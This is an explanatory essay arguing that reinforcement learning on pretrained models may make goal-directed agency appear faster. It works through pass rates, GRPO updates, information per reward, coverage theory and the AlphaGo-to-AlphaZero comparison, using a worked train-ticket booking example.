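# Why reinforcement learning on pretrained models may make agency arrive faster

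## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. RL produced the Go and video-game programs of the 2010s, usually after an enormous amount of practice. Developers now often apply it to large models that have already learned from text, images or recorded behaviour, and these models can need far less practice. Some researchers and forecasters infer that goal-directed behaviour could spread from one kind of work to the next faster than RL's earlier record suggests.

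### Booking a ticket in ten clicks

Suppose a program has to book a train ticket on a website. The booking takes ten clicks, and every page offers about twenty things to click on, only one of which is right. The website is the environment, the world in which the program acts. The program's policy is the rule, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each possible click on the page in view. An episode, or rollout, is one complete attempt, from the home page to a booked ticket or a dead end. The reward comes at the end and is 1 for the right ticket and 0 for anything else. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, describe the general case with a game in which the learner finds out whether it won or lost, but nobody tells it the correct move.

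Training adjusts the network's parameters, written θ, to raise the expected total reward. In the notation that the roboticist Eric Jang (2021) used in *Just Ask for Generalization*, the quantity to maximise is

R(θ) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_T, a_T) ]

where s is the situation at each step (the page), a is the action (the click) and T is the number of steps. E stands for an average over starting situations, such as different journeys and dates, and over the policy's own chance choices. Since the ticket program gets a single reward of 1 or 0 at the end, its R(θ) is simply the probability that an attempt succeeds.

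RL from scratch starts with a network whose weights are random, so it clicks more or less at random. Nearly every episode ends with a reward of 0, which leaves the algorithm little to reinforce. Pretraining is training on a large dataset before any reward is given, usually by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) or by copying recorded behaviour. Web text contains many booking forms and much advice on filling them in, so a model pretrained on it will probably click the "Continue" button more often than the link to the cookie policy. A policy's prior is what it already knows and tends to do when RL begins.

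Agency here means the behaviour of choosing and correcting many actions in a row to reach a goal. A program booking a train ticket shows a little agency if it finds the 9:40 full, goes back, picks the 10:10 and carries on to payment. This doesn't show whether the program has goals of its own, which it would pursue unasked. Agency and having one's own goals are easy to confuse in language models, because human text is full of purposes. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, discussing his post *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), gives the example of a model with only pretraining that continues "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat. He calls this goal-like but not yet a true goal, and adds that once the model can use tools, the expectations behind that remark can turn into real goal-seeking actions.

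### Counting the practice

Sample efficiency is the amount of interaction a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers measure it in environment steps, episodes or hours of play, and often report computing power as well. These measures can differ widely. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's AI chief, gave several well-known examples in his 2019 talk *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning*. On a set of 57 Atari games, a strong RL program needed 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to reach the level people reach in 15 minutes, about 330 times as long. Facebook's Go program played 20 million games against itself, which took only 14 days because 2,000 graphics processors shared the work. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, used 200 years of play, and OpenAI's robot hand spent 10,000 simulated years on a Rubik's cube. LeCun argued that needing this much practice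 is tolerable in games but hopeless in the physical world, which nobody can run faster than real time.

But his list includes AlphaStar, which learned to imitate human players before its 200 years of RL, so it did not learn from scratch. Agarwal and Schwarzer (2022) say in *Beyond Tabula Rasa* that from-scratch systems are the exception in large-scale RL problems. Comparing older RL with RL on pretrained models therefore requires checking what each older system started with.

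There is also the question of who pays for the earlier learning. Taylor and Stone distinguish a "total time" count, which charges it to the new task, from a "target task time" count, which treats it as a sunk cost. Let P be the cost of pretraining, s the cost of learning one task from scratch, and f the cost of learning it after pretraining. Over n tasks, pretraining pays for itself on the total count when

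P + nf < ns, that is, when n > P / (s − f).

With invented figures of P = 1,000,000, s = 5,000 and f = 1,000, the break-even point is 250 tasks. If we leave out P because it has already been spent, even the first task appears to take only a fifth as much, 1,000 instead of 5,000.

To measure how fast agency reaches new domains, it is mostly right to count only the training on the new task, since the general model already exists and its developers will reuse it. A claim that pretrained systems learn more efficiently overall would have to count the earlier training too. Taylor and Stone found that most of the methods they surveyed ignored the earlier training time, so the more favorable count has long been the usual one.

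They also distinguish "jumpstart", the performance a learner has before any practice on the new task, from "time to threshold", the practice it needs to reach a set level. A pretrained ticket program might succeed in 60% of its first attempts and reach 70% after a week of RL. A threshold of 65% would make RL look very quick, even though nearly all of that performance came from pretraining.

### Four premises

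The argument for faster agency runs as follows.

1. RL from scratch spends most of its experience on learning to perceive, on learning how the world responds to actions, and on stumbling upon a first success.
2. Pretraining supplies much of this before RL begins.
3. RL then needs comparatively few episodes to select and strengthen goal-directed behaviour that the model can already produce now and then.
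4. Agency can therefore appear in a domain soon after someone has built a usable reward for it.

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested human players in a way that bears on the first premise. Forty people played a small platform game without instructions and finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses. Forty others played the same game with new textures that hid what the objects were, and needed about 6,500. An RL program built for games with rare rewards took about 4 million inputs on either version. It started with no knowledge of ladders or fire, so the new textures did not slow it down. In a larger game, players averaged 1.8 minutes with normal graphics and 4.3 minutes when plain blocks replaced the recognisable objects. When the researchers hid every visual cue about objects at once, the average time rose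 to 20 minutes, deaths rose from about 3 to 40, and the players' paths looked almost random.

So prior knowledge helps people a great deal, but it is harder to tell how many of its 4 million inputs the program needed to acquire such knowledge. Even with the textures scrambled, people in the small game were still about 600 times as efficient as the program. They still understood gravity and the arrow keys, and they may also have a better way of learning. The experiment supports the direction of the first premise, but not the word "most".

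The third premise holds only if the pretrained model succeeds at least occasionally, because otherwise RL has no successes to reinforce. According to Jason Wei's *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the usual practice is to use imitation to raise the success rate above zero, after which the model does better learning from its own attempts. The fourth premise depends heavily on what counts as "usable", since a short script can check whether a ticket exists in the booking system but not whether a legal brief is good.

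### What "faster" could mean

People who expect faster agency may mean any of three things. The most modest is that a pretrained model needs fewer training episodes in each domain. The ticket program, for example, needs a thousand attempts where a randomly initialized network would need billions. Experiments can test this claim about sample efficiency directly.

A larger claim is that agents will become competent in new domains at shorter intervals. Needing fewer training episodes shortens those intervals only if episodes were the bottleneck. If engineers need six months to build a realistic copy of a booking site and a reliable check on the result, cutting the training run from a month to a week barely changes when agents become competent at booking. The intervals could also shrink because skill gained in one domain carries over to the next.

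The remaining sense is a more abrupt rise within a single domain. Byrnes gives the example of a problem that needs twenty correct steps in a row. A model with a 10% chance of getting each step right has a one in 10²⁰ chance of solving the problem, so no one will ever see it succeed. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 36% of the time. An observer who looks only at finished tasks would see the ability appear suddenly, even though the model had only become more reliable at each step. Pretraining does not always make the rise steeper, because a model that starts out succeeding at 40% of tasks has skipped the long period near zero and has less room to improve.

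### Who has argued it, and how strongly

The best-known analogy for the first two premises comes from LeCun's 2016 keynote at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) records him as saying that if intelligence is a cake, unsupervised learning is the bulk of it, supervised learning is the icing, and RL is the cherry. A few weeks later, in *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) estimated that a reward gives the machine a few bits of information per trial, a human label gives 10 to 10,000 bits, and predicting missing or future input gives millions, though he added that these last bits are unreliable. The keynote's abstract, *Predictive Learning*, presents predictive models of the world as a necessary part of planning and RL, and the slides say that RL without such a model does not really work outside games. LeCun was not forecasting a rapid spread of agents.

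Ankesh Anand's *Reinforcement Learning as a fine-tuning paradigm* (2022) takes the step from there to agency. Anand observed that an agent that starts blank must learn vision, physics and language while also trying to earn reward. He proposed using pretraining to teach those things and RL for what it does well, optimising a reward. His main evidence was OpenAI's work on summaries. Training a language model on human-written summaries teaches it to mimic them, including their factual errors. OpenAI instead asked people to rank summaries, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used its predictions as the reward. RL on that reward produced better summaries than imitation did at the same model size, and the advantage held as models grew.

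Anand had less evidence about agency itself. His examples were WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that browses the web in text form, and CLIPort, which used an image-and-text model to move objects on a table. Both relied mainly on imitation, and he said only that RL versions were not hard to imagine. In a forum comment, he expected methods that start from general pretrained models and need only "a tiny amount of fine-tuning" on the task itself, which closely matches the third premise. In the essay, he was confident about the method but did not predict any dates.

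Jang had argued a few months earlier that much of the RL might be unnecessary. Supervised learning makes good use of large, varied data and RL doesn't, so he suggested training a model to imitate both good and bad behaviour, labelled as such, and then asking it for the good behaviour. If that works, pretraining would bring agency even sooner, and RL would contribute less to it.

The boldest statement of the argument is Shunyu Yao's *The Second Half* (2025). Yao, who builds language-model agents, announced that RL "finally generalizes", with one recipe now handling software engineering, olympiad mathematics, creative writing and mouse and keyboard control. He explained the delay through OpenAI's history. The company had tried to turn the whole internet into a game for RL agents through its Universe and World of Bits projects. It later succeeded at the video game Dota and with robot hands but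 never came close to solving web navigation, and what an agent learned in one domain did not transfer to another. Yao thought the missing piece was priors. Researchers had worried most about the algorithm, somewhat about the environment and hardly at all about the prior, and he thought the order should be reversed.

Yao's own early work complicates the second premise. Around 2019 he trained a program named CALM to play text adventures, starting from the language model GPT-2. It still needed millions of RL steps to learn a single game, and the skill did not carry over to new games. A prior drawn from internet text was a poor fit for this kind of task. Yao thinks the improvement since then came from letting the model reason in words before it acts. Reasoning gives the model unlimited possible thoughts, none of which directly affects the world, so choosing among them at random would make learning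 harder. He compares this to adding infinitely many empty boxes to a choice between two boxes, one of which holds a million dollars. The average value of a random choice falls from half a million dollars to nothing. Pretraining helps because it has already made the useful thoughts more likely. Yao admits that he cannot fully explain why this works so well. He also conceded in 2025 that success on exams and games had not yet changed the economy much.

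Vladimir Nesov, who writes on AI forecasting, holds a narrower version of the argument. He thinks pretraining gives a model shallow general ability, while RL gives it deep ability in a narrow skill. RL used to fail on most skills, but starting from a pretrained model makes it work dependably on a wide variety of them. Developers still have to pick each skill and train it before release, so the deep abilities stay patchy. Nesov therefore accepts that RL needs fewer episodes after pretraining, but he thinks the gaps between domains depend on how quickly people can set up new training tasks. He thinks that would change if AI systems began to apply RL to themselves whenever they lacked a skill, or if someone found a form of RL as general as next-token prediction.

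### Three doubts

Priors from pretraining may help only temporarily. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-Based Pretraining* (2025) compares today's approach of pretraining followed by RL to AlphaGo, which learned from human games first, and contrasts it with AlphaZero, a successor that used no human games and played better. This objection concerns how far pretrained systems can go more than how soon they become useful, because priors can speed up early progress even if they limit it later. It would affect speed if human data steered RL away from better strategies early on.

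Another objection is that RL provides too little information to build much. Byrnes holds that an hour of RL computing conveys orders of magnitude less information than an hour of imitation learning, and Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* (2026) describes how hard it is to work out which of more than 100,000 tokens led to the reward. One reader replied to Byrnes that a few bits may be enough if they are the right ones, because a general habit of reasoning takes far fewer bits to describe than the facts about the world. If the reply is correct, RL can take little compute because it adds so little, but then it can only bring out what pretraining has already put in the model.

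Gains from RL may not transfer beyond the domain where the model was trained, and this is the doubt that matters most for how soon agency arrives. CALM's gains did not transfer, but Yao believes that reasoning in words has since solved the problem. If he is wrong, each new domain needs its own environment, reward and training run, even if that run takes few episodes.

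## How a starting policy changes the number of attempts needed

Whether RL needs few episodes after pretraining depends mainly on the pass rate p, the probability that a single attempt by the current policy succeeds. If the policy stays the same and the attempts are independent, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. When p is small, there is about a 37% chance of no success after 1/p attempts, and it takes about 3/p attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one.

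### The ticket booking in numbers

Take again the program that books a train ticket in ten clicks, but let each page offer ten things to click on instead of twenty, which keeps the numbers round. A program with random weights picks the right one with probability 1/10 each time, so

p = (1/10)^10 = 10^-10

and the first success takes ten billion attempts on average. At ten seconds per attempt, that is more than 3,000 years. Now suppose that pretraining has given the program a prior that is right 80% of the time on each page. Then

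p = 0.8^10 ≈ 0.107

and the first success takes about nine attempts, or a minute and a half. The pretrained program is only eight times as likely to make any one click correctly, but over ten clicks the advantage multiplies to 8^10, roughly a billion.

The same multiplication lowers the pretrained program's pass rate as tasks get longer. If it is still right on 80% of clicks, a booking that takes 100 clicks has a pass rate of about 2 × 10^-10, which is nearly as low as the rate for ten clicks from scratch. The first success would take about five billion attempts. To keep the pass rate at 0.107 over 100 clicks, the program would have to be right on 97.8% of them. A prior that lets RL succeed in few attempts on short tasks may therefore be useless on long ones.

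This calculation is crude because it allows only one right path and no going back. On real booking sites, users can recover from many wrong clicks, which raises p. The calculation also treats the program's mistakes as random. A program that always misreads a certain date format will fail every journey that depends on that format, however often it tries. An average pass rate of 10.7% could even mean that the program books the same one in nine or so journeys every time and never the rest, so retrying the failed ones would not help.

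### Learning from groups of attempts

A success helps only if the training algorithm can make use of it. Most RL on language models uses policy-gradient methods, which adjust the weights directly from the scores of the policy's own attempts. A common version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for the reasoning models in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the current policy produces a group of G answers, and a checker gives each answer a reward r. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for answer number i:

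A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. GRPO also limits how far one update can shift these probabilities and penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy.

Suppose 2 of 16 attempts at a booking succeed. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so each success gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. Every click in an attempt gets the same advantage, including those that made no difference. The helpful clicks stand out only over many attempts, because they turn up more often in the successes.

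If all 16 attempts fail, the mean is 0, every advantage is 0 and the attempts produce no update. The same happens if all 16 succeed. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call these groups silent. The probability that a group is useful is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With G = 16, the group size DeepSeek used, the random ticket program gets a useful group about 1.6 times in a billion, while the pretrained program gets one 84% of the time. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps. At 32 questions per step, the pretrained program would get about 27 useful groups in every step. The random program would need about 20 million steps to get its first, which is about 1,900 times as long as the whole R1-Zero run.

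Useful groups differ in how much they contribute. Bay and Yearick prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of a GRPO update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, √(k(G − k))/G, where k of the group's G attempts succeed. The standard deviation is 0.5 when half the attempts succeed and 0.24 when one in sixteen does. Hard problems therefore need bigger groups. For a problem that the model solves half the time, a group of 11 gives 95% of the average update that a very large group would give, but a problem solved 5% of the time needs a group of 69 to reach the same percentage.

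Pretrained models also produce many silent groups. Bay and Yearick applied their formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, had attempted 64 times each. On average, 32% of the problems would give no update with groups of 16, and 44% would give none with groups of 8. The model had failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded in all 64 on 7.2%. These percentages come from a fixed record of attempts and would change in real training as the model improved. In a simulated run, the silent share rose over time because more problems became easy.

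Developers can discard groups in which every attempt gets the same reward and sample new ones, as the DAPO algorithm does, but they still have to run the attempts they discard. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes giving every success an advantage of +1 and every failure −1, regardless of the rest of the group. A group of failures then still pushes the policy away from what it tried, so the missing signal comes from GRPO's comparison within groups, and RL can avoid it. But the random ticket program would gain little from this fix, because sixteen failures rule out only sixteen of ten billion click sequences and don't reveal which click was wrong.

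### How many bits a reward carries

Information theory gives a more general account that doesn't depend on GRPO. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a learner sees a correct solution to which it had given probability p, it gains −log₂ p bits, which is more the less it expected that solution. This is the most that supervised learning can extract from the example. A success-or-failure reward carries at most

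H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average. H(p) peaks at 1 bit when p = 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends, where the learner could have predicted the result.

| Pass rate p | Average attempts to first success | Chance that a group of 16 is useful | Bits from a correct solution, −log₂ p | Bits from a reward, H(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-10 (random clicks) | 10 billion | 0.00000016% | 33.2 | 0.0000000035 |
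| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.6% | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 1% | 100 | 15% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 10.7% (80% prior) | 9.3 | 84% | 3.2 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 2 | over 99.9% | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 1.01 | 15% | 0.014 | 0.08 |

A demonstration carries about ten billion times as much information as a reward for the random ticket program, but less than seven times as much for the pretrained program. The ratio falls mostly because a reward carries much more information for the pretrained program, and to a small extent because a demonstration carries less.

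The two columns measure slightly different things, which is why a reward looks more informative than a correct solution in the last row. The solution column gives the surprise of one particular answer, while the reward column averages over success and failure. When both are averaged in the same way, seeing the right answer always gives at least as much information as learning whether one's own guess was right.

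RL's rewards become informative late. The ticket program's pass rate has to increase tenfold nine times to get from 10^-10 to 10%, and each reward carries less than a tenth of a bit until the last of these increases. If each increase takes about the same amount of computing, RL from scratch uses nearly all of its computing on rewards that carry almost no information. That assumption is doubtful, since the known scaling laws mostly describe how prediction errors shrink, not how pass rates on a hard task grow. Even without it, RL with success-or-failure rewards works well only once the pass rate is appreciable, which in the table means somewhere above 1%.

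### Bits per token

These figures are for whole attempts, and an attempt by a modern model can be very long. The philosopher Toby Ord worked out the consequences in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from one token early in pretraining. Later the model can guess much of the text, and Ord puts the remaining information at about 3 bits per token. As a rough check, he assumed that GPT-4 has about 10^12 parameters, which can store some 3 × 10^13 bits, and that it was trained on about 10^13 tokens. Dividing the bits by the tokens also gives about 3 bits per token.

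In RL, the model must produce a whole attempt before it gets a reward. DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens on a competition mathematics problem, and a later version used about 23,000, so Ord estimates that training on such problems yields less than 1 bit of information per 10,000 tokens. He guesses that OpenAI's o3 needed about a million output tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour and a half, which gives less than 1 bit per million tokens. On long tasks, RL therefore provides roughly a millionth as much information per token as pretraining.

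Ord's figures are all ceilings, and a model may learn less from either kind of training. Developers can score partial success, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Bits also differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth little. Ord still thinks that a millionfold gap must matter in practice, and suspects that it results in less breadth. An attempt provides a full bit only at a 50% pass rate. This could be a problem for agents, because many practical uses require success rates above 99%, and a model close to that level gets little information from each further attempt.

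Written feedback could carry much more information than a finer score. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) compares a score from 1 to 10, which carries at most 3.3 bits, with 1,024 tokens of written comments, which could carry up to about 17,600 bits. Both figures are maximums, and comments on a failed booking would contain far fewer bits of useful advice.

### Why the runs are short all the same

RL on language models often brings large gains within a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and sometimes a visible gain within ten, although Ord's ceilings might lead one to expect very little. Each update uses many attempts (ten of R1-Zero's updates would use 5,120), but pretraining achieves almost nothing in ten updates.

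Part of the explanation is that nearly all of the few bits RL provides concern the task at hand. Next-token prediction trains a model on everything in the text, including names, spelling and phrasing, and most of that is irrelevant to booking a ticket. The other part is that a pretrained model already produces the correct sequence of clicks occasionally, and training it to do so most of the time takes far less information than teaching it to read.

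Two experiments with language models support this. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tested LoRA, a technique that freezes a model's original weights and trains only a small set of additional ones. The company calculated that R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or less than 700 kilobytes, which a small set of new weights should be able to hold. In the company's own RL runs on mathematics, the smallest version of LoRA did as well as retraining the entire model.

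Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO but changed only 13 parameters, 26 bytes in all. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example solutions, with the same 13 parameters, reached only 83%. With 120 parameters, RL reached 95% and SFT 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT has to absorb every detail of an example solution because nothing marks which details matter. In RL, the features that lead to success correlate with reward, and repeated sampling averages out the others.

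The GSM8K result probably overstates how much reasoning fits into 26 bytes. In a different test setup, the same model scored 88% before this training, so some of the improvement may have come from learning the expected answer format. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, and Llama models needed more trained numbers to do as well. But the gains extended to harder problems. In the second setup, training 13 numbers raised the model's average over six mathematics tests from 40% to 50%, while retraining all its weights raised it to 55%. A very small change therefore produced much of the improvement, as we would expect if the model started close to the goal.

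The two accounts of RL, as starved of information and as surprisingly quick, fit into one rough formula. Let D be the number of bits the policy still lacks. Each attempt supplies at most H(p) bits, so

attempts needed ≥ D / H(p).

For the random ticket program, D is 33.2 bits and H(p) is about 3.5 × 10^-9 bits, so it needs nearly ten billion attempts. For the pretrained program, D is 3.2 bits and H(p) is 0.49 bits, so it needs between six and seven. Pretraining has cut the missing information to about a tenth and made each reward about 140 million times as informative. The formula assumes that a single journey is the whole task and that the pass rate p stays fixed. In training, p rises, and each reward becomes more informative until the policy succeeds half the time. Even with these simplifications, the formula shows that the same RL algorithm can need far more attempts from scratch than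 after pretraining.

Disagreement remains over long tasks and unfamiliar skills. If a skill is far from anything in the pretraining data, D is large, and learning one bit per attempt is slow even at the ideal pass rate. Long attempts also take a lot of compute. A thousand updates with 512 attempts each, at a million tokens per attempt, use about 500 billion tokens. Training can therefore be expensive even if it needs fewer attempts, which is what the argument for faster agency relies on.

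### What the theory of coverage adds

The arithmetic so far assumes that the learner finds successes by chance. A cleverer algorithm might search more deliberately and so manage without a good prior. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, examined how far this can go. Their central concept is coverage, which is how much probability the starting policy gives to good solutions. They measure it with a coefficient,

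C = the largest value of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over all prompts x and responses y,

where π_ref is the starting policy and π* is the best policy available. A high C means poor coverage. If the best ticket program almost always books correctly, C is about 1/p, so roughly 9 for the pretrained program and ten billion for the random one.

Foster and colleagues count the responses an algorithm has to generate separately from the rewards it has to look up. They find that algorithms that deliberately seek out informative responses can learn from a moderate number of rewards, even when the starting policy has poor coverage. But in the worst case, the number of responses an algorithm must generate grows in proportion to C, up to a ceiling that depends on the problem's other parameters. This holds for every algorithm in their framework except those that look up the rewards of a large share of all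 possible responses.

The proof uses a case in which a single hidden response has a high reward and the starting policy gives it very little probability. An algorithm can find the response by drawing from the starting policy, which takes about C draws, or by searching through possible policies for one that favours it. The work required for that search grows exponentially with the number of features describing a response.

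The result rests on several assumptions. The algorithm can see responses only by sampling them, and it tries to maximize reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Every policy is the starting policy reweighted by a simple function of fixed features, and the best policy must also have this form. This is roughly like training only the last layer of a network. Real training changes all the layers, and nobody has shown that the theorem carries over exactly. The bound also describes the worst case, so a particular task may be much easier.

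Under the same assumptions, SpannerSampling, an algorithm from Foster and colleagues, comes close to the limit. It draws many responses but looks up the reward only for those that differ enough from the ones it has already scored. This would suit tasks where judging an answer takes much more effort than generating one.

Foster and colleagues also show that coverage of single steps can sometimes replace coverage of whole solutions. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, quantify the difference for a simplified language model in which each prompt has exactly one correct response. When only the final result earns a reward, the number of rewards needed grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the probability that the starting model gives to the correct response. This is the 1/p rule applied to learning rather than to a first success. If the starting model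 is no better than chance, the number in the worst case grows like k^N for a response of N tokens with k options each. When a checker confirms after each token whether the response is right so far, the number grows only like N × k. In the ticket example, with ten clicks and ten options for each, k^N is ten billion and N × k is a hundred. But the checker must be able to judge a half-finished booking, and for many kinds of work, building such a checker is harder than judging the result.

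Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Coverage Principle* that pretraining on next-token prediction tends to produce coverage, meaning that the model gives good responses enough probability for repeated sampling to find them. They also prove that this happens sooner than the usual measure of prediction error would suggest. In an experiment on finding paths through graphs, coverage sometimes got worse during training while prediction kept improving, so a better predictor isn't always a better starting point for RL. The proof assumes that the training data contains good responses to the task. Booking forms are common on the web, but a firm's internal accounting software may not be, so a model could start with a far lower pass rate on tasks that use it.

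### When coverage is zero

If p is exactly zero, the expected number of attempts, 1/p, is infinite, no group of attempts gives a learning signal, and H(p) is zero. In the framework of Foster and colleagues, every policy RL can aim for multiplies the starting probabilities by positive factors, so a solution whose probability starts at zero stays at zero.

A language model gives nearly every token some small probability, so its pass rate is rarely exactly zero, but a pass rate of 10^-30 is just as useless with any realistic number of attempts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu compared the base and post-trained versions of another Qwen model on 500 mathematics problems. Post-training had raised the probability of correct answers on many of them, but on the hardest, both versions had an estimated pass rate of zero. They take this as a sign that post-training had not let the model solve anything the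 base version couldn't already solve sometimes. However, an estimate of zero doesn't show whether a problem is impossible for a model or just hard, because a model that fails 64 times in a row, as Llama did on 4% of Big-Math, could still have a pass rate of more than 4%.

Wei described imitation as the usual way to raise a success rate above zero. Developers also continue pretraining on data that resembles the work they want, a stage known as mid-training, because ordinary web text contains few step-by-step records of people carrying out long tasks. They can also begin with easier tasks. A ticket program that never completes all ten clicks of a booking may manage the last three if it starts from a half-finished one. Once it does these reliably, training can start from an earlier page. Practice on easy journeys can also raise the pass rate on hard ones, because the same weights handle both.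 The 1/p rule doesn't account for this because it treats each task separately.

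## Board games: Go and chess

In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a Go program that learned first from human games and then through RL. A year later it published another that started from random play and beat the earlier program 100 games to 0. This is the strongest evidence that RL can work without pretraining. The reasons it worked in Go also help explain why nobody has yet done the same with language.

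### AlphaGo starts from human games

AlphaGo's training began with imitation. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes a policy network that learned to predict experts' moves from 30 million positions on an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, it picked the expert's move 57% of the time, against 44% for the best earlier programs. The team then copied this network's weights into another network and trained the copy with RL. The copy played whole games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After training, it won more than 80% of its games against the original network.

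By either of two reported figures, the RL stage took at most a quarter as long as the imitation stage, which fits the argument that a model with a good prior needs comparatively little RL. The paper's figures, as quoted in a forum thread, *Paper discussion*, are 1.28 million games (10,000 batches of 128) in one day on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). DeepMind's *AlphaGo tutorial slides* instead give one week for RL, and four weeks on 50 GPUs for imitation.

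The team also trained a value network to estimate who was winning, using 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the RL network played against itself. During a match, AlphaGo combined its networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. The policy network suggested moves to explore, and the value network helped evaluate the resulting positions.

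The imitation network was better at suggesting moves for the search, even though the RL network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one and so gives the search a poorer range of alternatives. The full system, running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

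### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero drop them

AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and saw no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) reports that after 36 hours of training it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. After three hours it had played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. It later rediscovered standard corner sequences and then came to prefer variations that professionals had not known. It understood "ladders", long capture sequences that people learn about early on, only late in training.

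*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

| Program | Starting point | Self-play games | Training time | Training hardware |
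|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | 30 million human positions | about 31 million | about 4 weeks of imitation, then 1 to 7 days of RL | 50 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | random weights | 4.9 million | 3 days | 64 GPUs to update the network |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger run | random weights | 29 million | 40 days | 64 GPUs to update the network |
| AlphaZero, chess | random weights | 44 million | 9 hours | 5,000 TPUs to play, 64 to update the network |
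| AlphaZero, shogi | random weights | 24 million | 12 hours | the same |
| AlphaZero, Go | random weights | 21 million | 34 hours | the same |

The short training times in the table depend on thousands of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Nine hours on 5,000 TPUs is about five years on one. A person playing ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million.

Counting only games makes learning from scratch look misleadingly efficient. AlphaGo Zero's first run used about a sixth as many self-play games as AlphaGo, but it examined roughly 250 times as many positions. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 search simulations before each move, while AlphaGo's training games used one network evaluation per move.

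The 100–0 score also exaggerates the benefit of leaving out human games, because DeepMind had improved the network's design at the same time. Silver and colleagues compared the old and new designs using the same training data. The new type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. The final AlphaGo Zero was rated about 1,450 points above the version that beat Lee Sedol, so the new design could account for most of the gap.

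AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison. It used the same network design and RL algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human data, and AlphaGo Zero's larger run beat it 89–11. Master also used some hand-designed inputs, so human games were not the only difference. The team also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design only to imitate human players. It was stronger than the self-play program at first, but the self-play program overtook it within 24 hours. Because the imitation network had no RL training, this test doesn't show how imitation followed by RL would compare. Together, these comparisons suggest that human games gave a head start of less than a day and that leaving them out did not lower the final strength.

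### Why random play was enough

If the arithmetic of the ticket program applied to Go, a randomly initialised network would have learned almost nothing. It doesn't apply because Go has several properties that most tasks lack.

The program had a perfect, fast simulator. DeepMind gave it the exact rules, so it could work out the position after any sequence of moves, and 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds. A program that buys tickets on a live website cannot practice this way, because it can't make a payment 1,600 times and undo it each time.

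Every game also ended in an exact result. AlphaGo Zero's training used a scoring system that a computer can apply to any final position, and it limited games to 722 moves. The computer could therefore determine the winner correctly even when both players were very weak.

Search then turned a weak policy into a stronger one at every move. In each simulation, the program repeatedly chose the move with the highest value of

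Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N).

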